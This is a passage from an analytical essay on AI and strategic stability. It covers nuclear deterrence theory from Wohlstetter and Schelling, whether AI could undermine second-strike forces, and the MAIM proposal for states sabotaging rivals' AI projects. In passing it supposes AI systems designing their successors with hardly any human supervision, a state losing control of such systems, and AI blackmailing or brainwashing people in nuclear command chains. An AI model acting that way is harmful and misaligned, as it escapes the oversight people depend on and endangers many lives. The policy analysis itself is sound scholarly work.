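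The dreadnought race allowed much more time to correct mistakes than an AI race might. A battleship took two to three years to build, and rivals could count it once it was launched. Britain could misread the evidence in 1909, order eight ships and learn the truth before anything irreversible happened. A government that misjudges a rival's AI by six months may not have time to discover its mistake before acting, especially if it believes the next system will decide the contest. A lead in dreadnoughts also did not compound, because the ships could not help design their successors. The Admiralty feared in 1909 that Germany might overtake Britain before it could respond, but even if that had happened, Britain could have kept ordering ships and tried to catch up. The window argument is strongest when a government expects no second chance, so British restraint is only weak evidence of how a government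 would act in that situation.

Fisher's proposal also meant open war, with British ships firing on Kiel. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI project could try a cyberattack and deny it. Britain's decision not to attack the German fleet is weak evidence that a government would refuse that less risky option.

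## Mutual nuclear vulnerability and the fear of being struck first

The number of warheads is a much worse guide to which nuclear power can deter the other than the number of dreadnoughts was to which navy would win a battle. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army or navy, so a few dozen weapons that are certain to get through deter better than thousands that the enemy could destroy on the ground. Strategists who think nuclear weapons have kept the peace therefore usually credit secure retaliation much more than equal arsenals. If they are right, near-equality in AI adds little to the peace between two nuclear powers, but AI could endanger that peace by making retaliation less certain.

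### Why equal arsenals are not enough

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States responded by speeding up its bomber and missile programmes. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) argued that this confused deterrence with matching Soviet weapons. Deterring an attack requires the ability to strike back after being hit. A state can match its enemy weapon for weapon and still lack that ability, because one outdated atomic bomb might destroy a great many jets and missiles at their bases.

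Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, criticised the journalist Richard Rovere for claiming that ten obsolete American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with 10,000 nuclear missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving an attack with that many missiles, even if the ten were kept at separate bases in shelters that could withstand anything except a hit close enough to put them in the crater.

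Survival is also only one of the hurdles he listed. A retaliatory force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Because the chances multiply, a weapon with an 80 percent chance at each of the five wartime hurdles has about a 33 percent chance of clearing them all, so about 33 weapons in a force of 100 would destroy their targets. If the enemy's attack destroys 90 percent of the force and the other chances stay the same, only about four would.

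Wohlstetter feared that at critical moments in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack. The danger was smaller than he thought, because the Soviet missile force grew much more slowly than Americans expected. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated it at 10 to 25 intercontinental missiles, after years of forecasts in the hundreds. The British Admiralty had made a similar mistake in 1909, when it overestimated German shipbuilding. But Wohlstetter's distinction between owning weapons and being able to retaliate with them still held. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, treated it as an open question whether even large numbers of well-protected missiles would guarantee deterrence.

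In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) used an example to show that equal forces are not necessarily stable. In it, a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker that fires one missile at each target leaves half of them, and one that fires two at each leaves a quarter.

| Missiles on each side | Missiles needed to cut the victim to 100 | Victim's missiles left if the attacker fires all of its own |
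|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 400 | 800 | 200 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 400 |

The two sides are equal in every row, but the balance is fragile in the first row and stable in the last. In this example, more weapons make both sides safer. Schelling warned that his picture was greatly simplified, and this conclusion depends on each missile destroying at most one other. In the 1970s both superpowers put several warheads on each missile. With three warheads each, 800 missiles carry the 2,400 warheads that the attacker needs.

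North Korea shows how little equality of power matters to a state's security today. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He adds that nearby Seoul is also exposed to conventional missiles, so nuclear weapons don't fully explain this security.

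### The fear of going second

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked how fear alone could lead two clear-thinking governments into a war that neither wanted. The later book version begins with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

The game below models the problem with two states. Each number is an illustrative value of an outcome to one of the states.

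| Outcome | Vulnerable forces | Secure second strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes first | -20 | -90 |
| Both strike at once | -60 | -95 |
| The other side strikes first | -100 | -100 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side is about to attack. When forces are vulnerable, striking is worth -20 × (1 - *p*) - 60*p*, or -20 - 40*p*, and waiting is worth -100*p*, so striking is better when *p* is above 1/3. Peace is still the best outcome for both states, and a government attacks only because it fears being struck first.

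With secure second strikes, striking is worth -90 - 5*p* and waiting is still worth -100*p*, so a government should strike only if *p* is above 18/19, or about 95 percent. Schelling expresses the threshold as odds, the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. Those odds are 20 to 40 in the first case and 90 to 5 in the second, because secure forces make an unnecessary attack much worse for the attacker and remove most of the penalty for waiting.

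Whether a country's forces could survive a first strike matters most when a warning may be false. In November 1979, someone loaded a training exercise into the computers of the American air defence command, and the screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of one. A country whose forces could not survive a first strike would have had a much stronger reason to fire before the check was complete.

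Schelling found that when two calculating players fear attack from each other, the danger either stays at its original level or jumps to certainty, rather than building gradually as each side reacts to the other's fear. Suppose both governments know that each has a 10 percent chance of attacking through madness or mistake, and that each should strike first only if the other's chance of attacking exceeds 1/3. Neither has reason to strike, each knows this about the other, and the danger stays at 10 percent. If one side's chance is instead 40 percent, the other should attack in self-defence, and the first, knowing this, should attack as well.

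Fright itself makes people more likely to shoot. Suppose each side starts with a 5 percent chance of shooting and adds half of whatever chance it sees in the other. Both settle at 10 percent. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead, both settle at 50 percent, which is above the threshold at which even a calm government with vulnerable forces would attack. Real crises probably involve both calculation by leaders and fear among the people who watch the radar screens.

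In the game, a state is tempted to strike when its enemy cannot hit back, so the enemy's ability to retaliate restrains it. Schelling concluded that a state with no intention of attacking should want its enemy to have invulnerable submarines too, since an enemy that feels safe has less reason to fire early. He compared the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. A state whose lead in AI allowed it to find its rival's submarines might therefore be less safe than if it could not find them.

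### Preemptive wars, small wars and the search for an edge

Wars started out of fear of being struck first are very rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states since 1816 on a standard list and found only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967. That is under 5 percent, and the first is debatable, since German leaders in 1914 also had a preventive motive, the fear of Russia's growth. Reiter thinks governments hold back partly because striking first damages the attacker politically. Counts that include preventive wars are far higher, at between a fifth and a third of major wars between states since Napoleon.

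Reiter's count is good evidence against the idea that tense crises regularly lead to preemptive war. It is weaker evidence about nuclear powers, because none of his three wars had nuclear weapons on both sides. The count also leaves out crises in which leaders nearly attacked. If a preemptive nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people, it is worth a great deal of effort to reduce even a very small chance of one in each crisis.

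Secure retaliation may also make smaller wars easier to start. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this in 1965, and scholars now call it the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are sure that nuclear war would be suicidal, each may expect the other to put up with a limited attack. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan sent troops across the line dividing Kashmir. India fought to drive them out but kept its ground forces on its side of the line.

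The paradox has a limit, because a small attack is safe only if the war does not escalate. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the one with the better army. Even a small attack is therefore dangerous if the victim regards the target as vital, and a government may not know whether its rival sees a particular data centre that way.

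Some historians and strategists doubt that secure retaliation ever ended the nuclear competition. Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) that American leaders in the later Cold War thought the nuclear balance could shift and competed to shift it. The US Navy used seabed microphones and its own attack submarines to track Soviet missile submarines. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that a typical American warhead launched from a submarine had a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance by 2017. In Schelling's example, raising the chance from 50 to 80 percent cuts the number of warheads needed against 800 missiles from 2,400 to fewer than 1,200.

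People who believe in the nuclear revolution reply that military bureaucracies and domestic politics drove much of this spending, and that neither superpower ever used its supposed edge to attack. But both sides can accept that states with secure second-strike forces kept looking for ways to eliminate their rivals' forces. Such states are likely to use AI for the same purpose. Schelling thought that each side had to keep trying to detect submarines, in case the other succeeded, while hoping that detection was impossible.

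### Could AI take retaliation away?

Advanced AI could in principle prevent retaliation at three of Wohlstetter's hurdles. It could find submarines and mobile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, disable command systems so that the surviving forces never received an order to retaliate, or perfect missile defence to intercept the missiles those forces fired.

Fearon's 2025 essay makes the fullest case against all of these. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on AI progress stopping soon. He warns, though, that debate can't be productive if people may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, since nobody could prepare for every possible threat.

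#### Finding the weapons

An attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of the victim's nuclear forces at about the same moment, because one surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Suppose the victim has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of sinking each. The chance of sinking all 12 is about 0.02 percent. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 90 percent, the chance of sinking all 12 is still only 28 percent, and at 99 percent it is 89 percent.

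This calculation assumes that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others', so it understates the risk of losing them all. A new detection method might expose all 12 at once, though a flaw in it might also spare them all. The risk of exposure is a good reason for a state to keep bombers and mobile missiles as well, because a breakthrough in ocean sensing would not reveal a missile truck in a forest.

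Fearon thinks the attacker could not reliably estimate its chances of success. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random or hide weapons in the ocean or in remote orbits. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which makes the stronger claim that combining the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers.

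*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, treats hiding versus finding as one of the contests that AI will affect. Among other things, it recommends that the American military use AI for deception, which makes sense only if AI can help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. For example, engineers can use a program that recognises missile trucks to test which fake trucks fool it. However, the report is about warfare in general, and deception that protects tanks for an afternoon may not protect a submarine for 30 years.

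Wohlstetter would have been less comfortable than Fearon with an argument from uncertainty. He complained that commentators were reassured by their own ignorance of Soviet missiles, when only the attacker's uncertainty could deter an attack. The attacker chooses when to strike and can wait until its forces look ready. Fearon's point about rehearsal largely answers this objection, since the attacker would be uncertain too, but it is weakest when a government trusts its AI's simulations too much.

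#### Cutting the chain of command

A cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command system might seem easier than sinking its submarines, but even a successful one would probably have only a temporary effect. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Nuclear command systems are already largely separate from other networks, and Fearon expects that states would separate them more thoroughly if the threat became more serious. Commanders could also use strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the system, but he thinks this ability would create even bigger problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

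A state can also arrange for its forces to act without orders from the capital. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Burdette's advice to use mission command, in which subordinates decide how to carry out a commander's intent, applies the same idea to conventional war. With nuclear weapons, however, Wohlstetter warned that very decentralised control makes accidents more likely, and so fails his first hurdle, safe operation in peacetime. A government that fears AI attacks on its communications might give more officers the power to fire, which would make it harder to disarm but more likely to start a war by mistake.

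#### Stopping the missiles

Fearon considers missile defence the least promising of the three routes. The attacker can add hypersonic missiles that change direction unpredictably, weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit, and cheap decoys. It can also avoid the shield altogether. Russia has worked on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers do with drugs.

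Fearon says AI would have to provide either a successful disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, but two imperfect capabilities could do more together than either could alone. Suppose the victim has 1,000 warheads. A first strike that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 50, and a defence that stops 90 percent lets 100 through if there is no first strike. With both, about five get through. Almost no government would accept the loss of five cities. But a leader who believed war was coming anyway might compare five with the hundreds his country could lose by waiting.

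#### What the countermeasures cost

Fearon makes a good case that AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces. His argument is weaker when progress is very fast. A state can build decoys in months, but new submarines take many years. If AI made research on submarine detection ten times faster, as in the example from Pruet and colleagues, a fleet could be exposed well before its replacement was ready. Fearon recognises a similar problem with conventional missiles, and says it would help if the defender had time to adjust or could use the same AI. A near-peer would have similar AI within months, while a distant follower might not. Closeness in AI would then contribute to nuclear stability by shortening the period in which one side's forces were exposed.

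The adjustments can themselves be dangerous. A state that doubts its submarines might plan to fire its missiles on warning of an attack, before they could be destroyed. It might keep armed bombers in the air, or hide nuclear devices near its rival's ports. Each of these makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of an accident. Fearon doubts that a government would plan a disarming strike just because AI had improved its chances. He thinks the likelier danger is the one Schelling described, mutual fear in an intense crisis.

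CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 to study such a crisis. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, represented a state defending an ally against a nuclear rival. The organisers told one group, but not the other, how advanced the rival's military AI was. In the first round, before any fighting, the two groups' strategies did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and over 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves.

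The result is only modestly reassuring. With 29 players, the exercises could easily have missed a moderate effect. The scenario also gave both states a second-strike capability, so it did not test what happens when AI puts that capability at risk. The uninformed group did worry more about what it didn't know and used diplomacy more, which suggests that uncertainty can lead to caution when people feel safe enough to talk.

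### When a state wrongly thinks it is vulnerable

AI can make a crisis more dangerous even if it cannot find a single submarine, because a government in Schelling's game acts on the payoffs it believes it faces. Suppose two states have secure forces, but one wrongly thinks the other's new AI can locate its submarines. It now expects firing at the same moment as its rival to leave it 20 points better off than being struck first, when the true figure is 5. Its threshold for attacking falls from 95 percent to about 82 percent.

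That change is fairly small, and the mistake does more harm by raising *p*, the state's estimate of the chance of an attack. A state that thinks its forces are exposed will also think that its rival is tempted to attack, because it assumes the rival is in the first column of the table and would lose only 20 by striking first. It may put its forces on alert to protect them. The rival, which has found nothing, sees missiles leaving their bases for no apparent reason and raises its own estimate of the chance of an attack.

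In 1981, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, which it was not. According to a secret American review completed in 1990, the search drew on a computer model that rated Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. Soviet officials thought their country would be safe at 60 and dangerously weak below 40, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The model did not lead to war, but it made an unfounded fear look like a measurement. A modern AI system trained on the same suspicions could make such a fear much more persuasive.

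False beliefs about AI would be hard to correct. A state can show that it has a weapon by testing it, but it has no comparable way to show that it can't find its rival's submarines. Opening its secret programmes to inspectors would help, but would also reveal to the rival which sensors it has and where they fail. A laboratory that exaggerates its model's abilities to investors makes the problem worse, because foreign intelligence services read those claims too.

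A government might also make the opposite mistake and wrongly believe that its AI has located the rival's forces. It might then press its demands harder in a crisis because it thinks it can win a war, while the rival, knowing that its forces are safe, would refuse to give way. Fearon thinks widespread hacking might encourage caution, because a government that suspects an intruder in its systems can't be sure that any complicated operation will work. He expects this effect only if both sides are about equally exposed, which is more likely between near-peers.

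An attack meant to slow a rival's computers could also knock out its radars and satellites, and the rival may mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. CSIS warns that a state trying to disable a rival's military AI might blind the rival completely and set off a "dead hand", an automated system like the one the Soviet Union built to launch nuclear weapons if an attack killed its leaders.

### Whether AI has a second strike of its own

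This section has so far treated AI as a threat to nuclear retaliation. The argument that near-equals deter each other also requires AI to be a means of retaliation, because it assumes that a follower could use its AI to respond to an attack. Enough of that AI would have to survive the attack, and the surviving AI would have to be capable of doing unacceptable damage.

Surviving a raid is the easier condition to meet, because a state can copy its models and disperse its data centres. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, also suggests spare facilities in allied countries and the capacity to rebuild. But a copied model needs chips to run on. If an attack destroyed nine tenths of a state's chips, the state would still have its best model but could run only a tenth as many copies, perhaps for years if it depended on foreign factories for replacements.

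A rival's breakthrough makes the follower's data centres less valuable without damaging them. A hydrogen bomb from 1960 would destroy a city today as thoroughly as it would have then, but an AI model built for hacking is useful only against flaws that the other side hasn't repaired. Suppose the follower's model knows of 100 serious flaws in the leader's systems, and the leader's new model has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If the leader repairs the flaws it finds, about five will remain. Those may be enough for one damaging attack but probably not for a long campaign, and the leader could remove several at once by replacing one badly written program.

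The follower would have some time, because finding a flaw does not repair it. Hospitals, water companies and power stations often run old software for years. A leader whose AI can write all the necessary fixes in a week may still need many months to get them installed, and until then the follower's older model could still do some harm.

The follower could prepare by breaking into the leader's networks beforehand. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies in the United States, apparently to be able to disrupt those services in a future conflict. Such access resembles the hidden weapons that Fearon describes, but it makes a poor deterrent. A country can show that it has missile submarines without revealing where they are, but a government that proves it can switch off a particular power grid helps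 the grid's owner find and close the way in. If it offers no proof, its rival may not believe the threat.

Damage of this kind is also much smaller than the destruction of cities. A blackout lasting several weeks could kill many people and do great economic damage, yet a government that expected its new AI to give it lasting dominance might accept that. The follower could threaten something more frightening, such as publishing a model that helps anyone design a dangerous virus. But the virus could also infect the follower's own people, which makes the threat hard to believe from any government that still expects to survive.

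A follower's AI therefore helps it recover from an attack much more than it helps it retaliate. The follower can keep its researchers, copies of its models and some of its chips, and try to build a comparable system before the leader has finished using its advantage. This reduces what the leader can gain, but it doesn't threaten the leader with unbearable harm. The United States and China can make that threat with their nuclear arsenals, but a state without nuclear weapons could be only four months behind in AI and still have no comparable way to punish an attack. The follower's AI is also most threatening before the leader's breakthrough, while the flaws it knows about are still unfixed, so a threat of sabotage such as MAIM would have to work then.

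## Deterrence by the threat to sabotage AI projects

A follower that cannot threaten the leader's cities may still be able to wreck its data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, bases a theory of deterrence on that possibility. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predict that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems about to give the rival a monopoly on superintelligence, and that this threat will deter the rival from seeking one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

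### The argument and its premises

MAIM prevents a bid for dominance only if all five of these premises are true:

1. A superintelligence in one state's hands would threaten the survival of its rivals, because that state might dominate them or might lose control of the system.
2. Rivals can see a project getting close to superintelligence.
3. They can disable the project before it succeeds.
4. The conflict that follows stays limited, so a rival would rather attack the project than live with the danger.
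5. Every government that could attempt such a project knows all this, and therefore holds back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe MAIM as the situation the great powers are already in, because the largest AI projects are easy to find and easy to damage. They also advise governments on how to keep that situation stable, and this advice could be good even if the description is wrong. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the advice. It says governments should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and plan responses that start small and grow (an escalation ladder). They should also open their own projects to some inspection and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

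In December 2025 Delaney estimated how likely the description is to be right. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. He also gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold. Lowering or raising all three estimates by ten points changes the result to 15 or 39 percent.

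Hendrycks and Khoja supply some evidence against the description. They say that most leading AI companies plan to fully automate AI research, which is the activity MAIM is supposed to deter. If foreign threats were already working, the companies would presumably be more discreet. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asks why states weren't already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project was yet close enough to superintelligence to be worth attacking. If so, MAIM is a forecast that nobody has tested.

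### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear retaliation | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | The enemy's society | The enemy's AI project |
| When a state carries it out | After the enemy attacks | Before the enemy's project succeeds |
| What triggers it | A nuclear attack | A judgement that the project has become too dangerous |
| What the state needs | Weapons that survive the attack | A way to reach the project in time |
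| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states agree on something more stable |

The threat of sabotage is in one respect more believable than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A government whose cities are already in ruins gains little by destroying its enemy's, so the enemy may doubt that it would. Sabotaging a dangerous AI project removes the danger, which gives a government good reason to carry out the threat. Failure is also less harmful. If nuclear deterrence fails, millions of people die, but if a state ignores a threat of sabotage and the sabotage works, the two rivals are roughly back where they started.

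The disadvantage of MAIM is that a state has to judge that a project will soon cause harm before it has harmed anyone, whereas a government that retaliates after a nuclear attack doesn't need to predict anything. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, although both would usually be called prevention. Iran is an awkward model for a theory of deterrence because it kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage and threats, until Israel and the United States bombed it.

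Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and visible, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's weapons will probably survive and reach their targets, nuclear weapons don't escape their owners' control, and everyone understands all of this. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM involves no retaliation. A state doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike if it acts first, and sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it. They are right about both points, but a state that acts first has even more need of three other features on the list: a clear trigger, good visibility and a high chance of success.

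### Whether a rival's superintelligence threatens survival

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either country would get far enough ahead to dominate the other, since China could steal the leading model or rely on its nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of a few months today is weak evidence of how large the gap will be after one side fully automates its AI research, which could let that side leap ahead. Their argument applies more strongly to China than it would to a follower with as many chips as the leader, because such a follower could stay only a few months behind.

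The danger that a rival will lose control of its AI system doesn't depend on the size of the rival's lead. Hendrycks and Khoja think even a state's allies would have reason to be alarmed if it let AI systems design their successors with hardly any human supervision. Nearly equal powers therefore have a reason to threaten to sabotage each other's projects even if neither could dominate. But if a state's own project is just as reckless, sabotaging its rival's removes only half of the danger.

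### Seeing the project in time

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why governments may not see how far a rival's AI project has advanced. Counting chips can miss a better algorithm. Senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Finally, a spy who can monitor a project can often steal from it, so the other side will treat monitoring as a hostile act and hide more.

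Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and fail to act in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think MAIM reduces the problem because it includes inspections and regular talks. This is a fair defence of their advice but not of their description, because governments that can't see each other's projects, for whatever reason, aren't deterring them.

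Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND worry more about what governments would do to avoid missing anything. Mazarr repeats their warning in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that rivals would have to watch each other with near-paranoid suspicion, and that a small provocation could end the peace between them.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has secretly begun fully automated AI research. An intelligence agency would detect a real project 90 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. About a third of its alarms would then be real. If fear of missing a project led the agency to accept weaker evidence, it might detect 99 percent of real projects but raise a false alarm 30 percent of the time when there was none. Only about 15 percent of its alarms would then be real.

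Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger of attacking too early also exists without MAIM. Their escalation ladder should help somewhat, since a small act of sabotage does less harm than a missile strike if the alarm is false. But the victim would probably become more secretive, which would make the next alarm harder to check.

#### Where to draw the line

Even a government with excellent spies has to decide what counts as too close. Hendrycks proposes treating thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement as a red line, a threshold that would provoke sabotage if a rival crossed it. Abecassis objects that this is the last point at which a rival could respond. If superintelligence followed within days or weeks, nobody could detect the research, decide what to do and stop it in time. There might also be no particular day when a project crossed the line, because AI systems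 take over research gradually. An ambitious state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Drawing the line earlier is also difficult. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so a ban on dangerous progress would also cover ordinary products. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they may keep finding ways to improve it after its main training ends.

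Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence requires precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them by shutting down the power grid. If talks fail to make a threshold clear, a small first act of sabotage can.

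The example shows that a state can deter without saying exactly what it would punish, but the state still has to detect the act. Americans would notice if their power went out, but a rival's automated research is harder to detect because it happens inside the rival's own buildings.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because the state threatens to attack if its rival crosses the line but needs inspections to know whether it has. The state could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be close to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary states will accept inspections only if they have a strong reason to, and that mutual threats provide one. This is partly convincing, because a state with nothing to hide could use inspections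 to avoid a mistaken attack, but a state making a bid would still refuse.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than research. But his version would prevent all advanced AI development, including much that is useful, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to let most of it continue.

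### Disabling it

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild a damaged data centre, train its model somewhere else or divide the work among many sites. Abecassis adds that developers monitor training closely and can restore a copy saved before the interference. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed development, but he has not seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, stop it. He admits that the sample is small, and players' guesses about sabotage are weak evidence of its real effects.

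Hendrycks and Khoja think critics underestimate how vulnerable the projects are to sabotage. The most advanced models require billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they would be difficult to put underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. A project could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its research.

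Recent events in the Gulf partly support this. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that came down near a third data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it. AFP's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reported Amazon's account of structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) identified the drones as Iranian. Amazon's guards and fences could keep out intruders but were not designed to stop an air attack. Six months later, most of the damaged capacity was still offline, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

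A few drones therefore put data centres out of action for about as long as the usual estimate of America's lead over China. But AP found that the disruption to Amazon's services was local and limited. The company has data centres in 39 regions and told customers to move their work elsewhere. The centres that were hit were cloud facilities serving ordinary businesses and governments. A frontier training run would be much harder to move because it uses a huge number of chips at once, and the centres built for such work are larger and easier to hit.

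The attacks are weaker evidence of whether a government would choose to strike a rival's AI project. AFP also reported that stray weapons had hit Gulf cities, so the damage alone doesn't prove that Iran was aiming at the data centres. Iran was already at war, so it had much less reason to fear escalation than China or the United States would have in peacetime.

Sabotage will also become less effective if AI needs less hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, so they think deterrence could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay the most dangerous projects by some years. They therefore disagree mostly about how long the delay would last, and nobody has a good estimate.

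### Keeping the conflict small

Sabotage could start a war worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. In 2018 an official review of American nuclear policy indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might therefore prefer to risk American domination than sabotage American projects. The United States could strengthen this effect by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, which would make China's threat of sabotage hard to believe.

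Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call threats to sabotage AI development unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. They expect other governments to accept this view as they learn what superintelligence could do, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments may well change their minds about what justifies an attack, but one that has just lost a data centre to sabotage is unlikely to agree that its attacker acted in self-defence.

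The power-grid example also counts against MAIM, because if vague American threats have protected the grid from cyberattack, similar threats could protect American data centres from sabotage.

The escalation ladder is meant to keep the conflict small by giving both sides a chance to stop. Its lower rungs are plausible, since states already hack one another regularly without going to war. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how those rungs might disappear. A well-protected project could use many AI systems to find and fix its own security flaws, and better surveillance could catch infiltrators. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a decisive system there, risking nuclear war. The same could happen if just one rival lacked the skill for quieter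 methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They add that a state that does so anyway warns the others about its intentions. But a company needs many of the same protections to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, and it can't leave a gap that only a foreign government will use. According to Delaney, supporters of MAIM might even have to argue against the highest level of cybersecurity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes the opposite approach of deterring conflict by making American AI more resilient.

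Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence. An unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater.

### Whether anyone would hold back

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that even a believable threat might not deter. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave the programme up or continued and suffered sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should direct their threats at especially dangerous activities, such as fully automated research. A state that avoided those could keep the rest of its AI programme.

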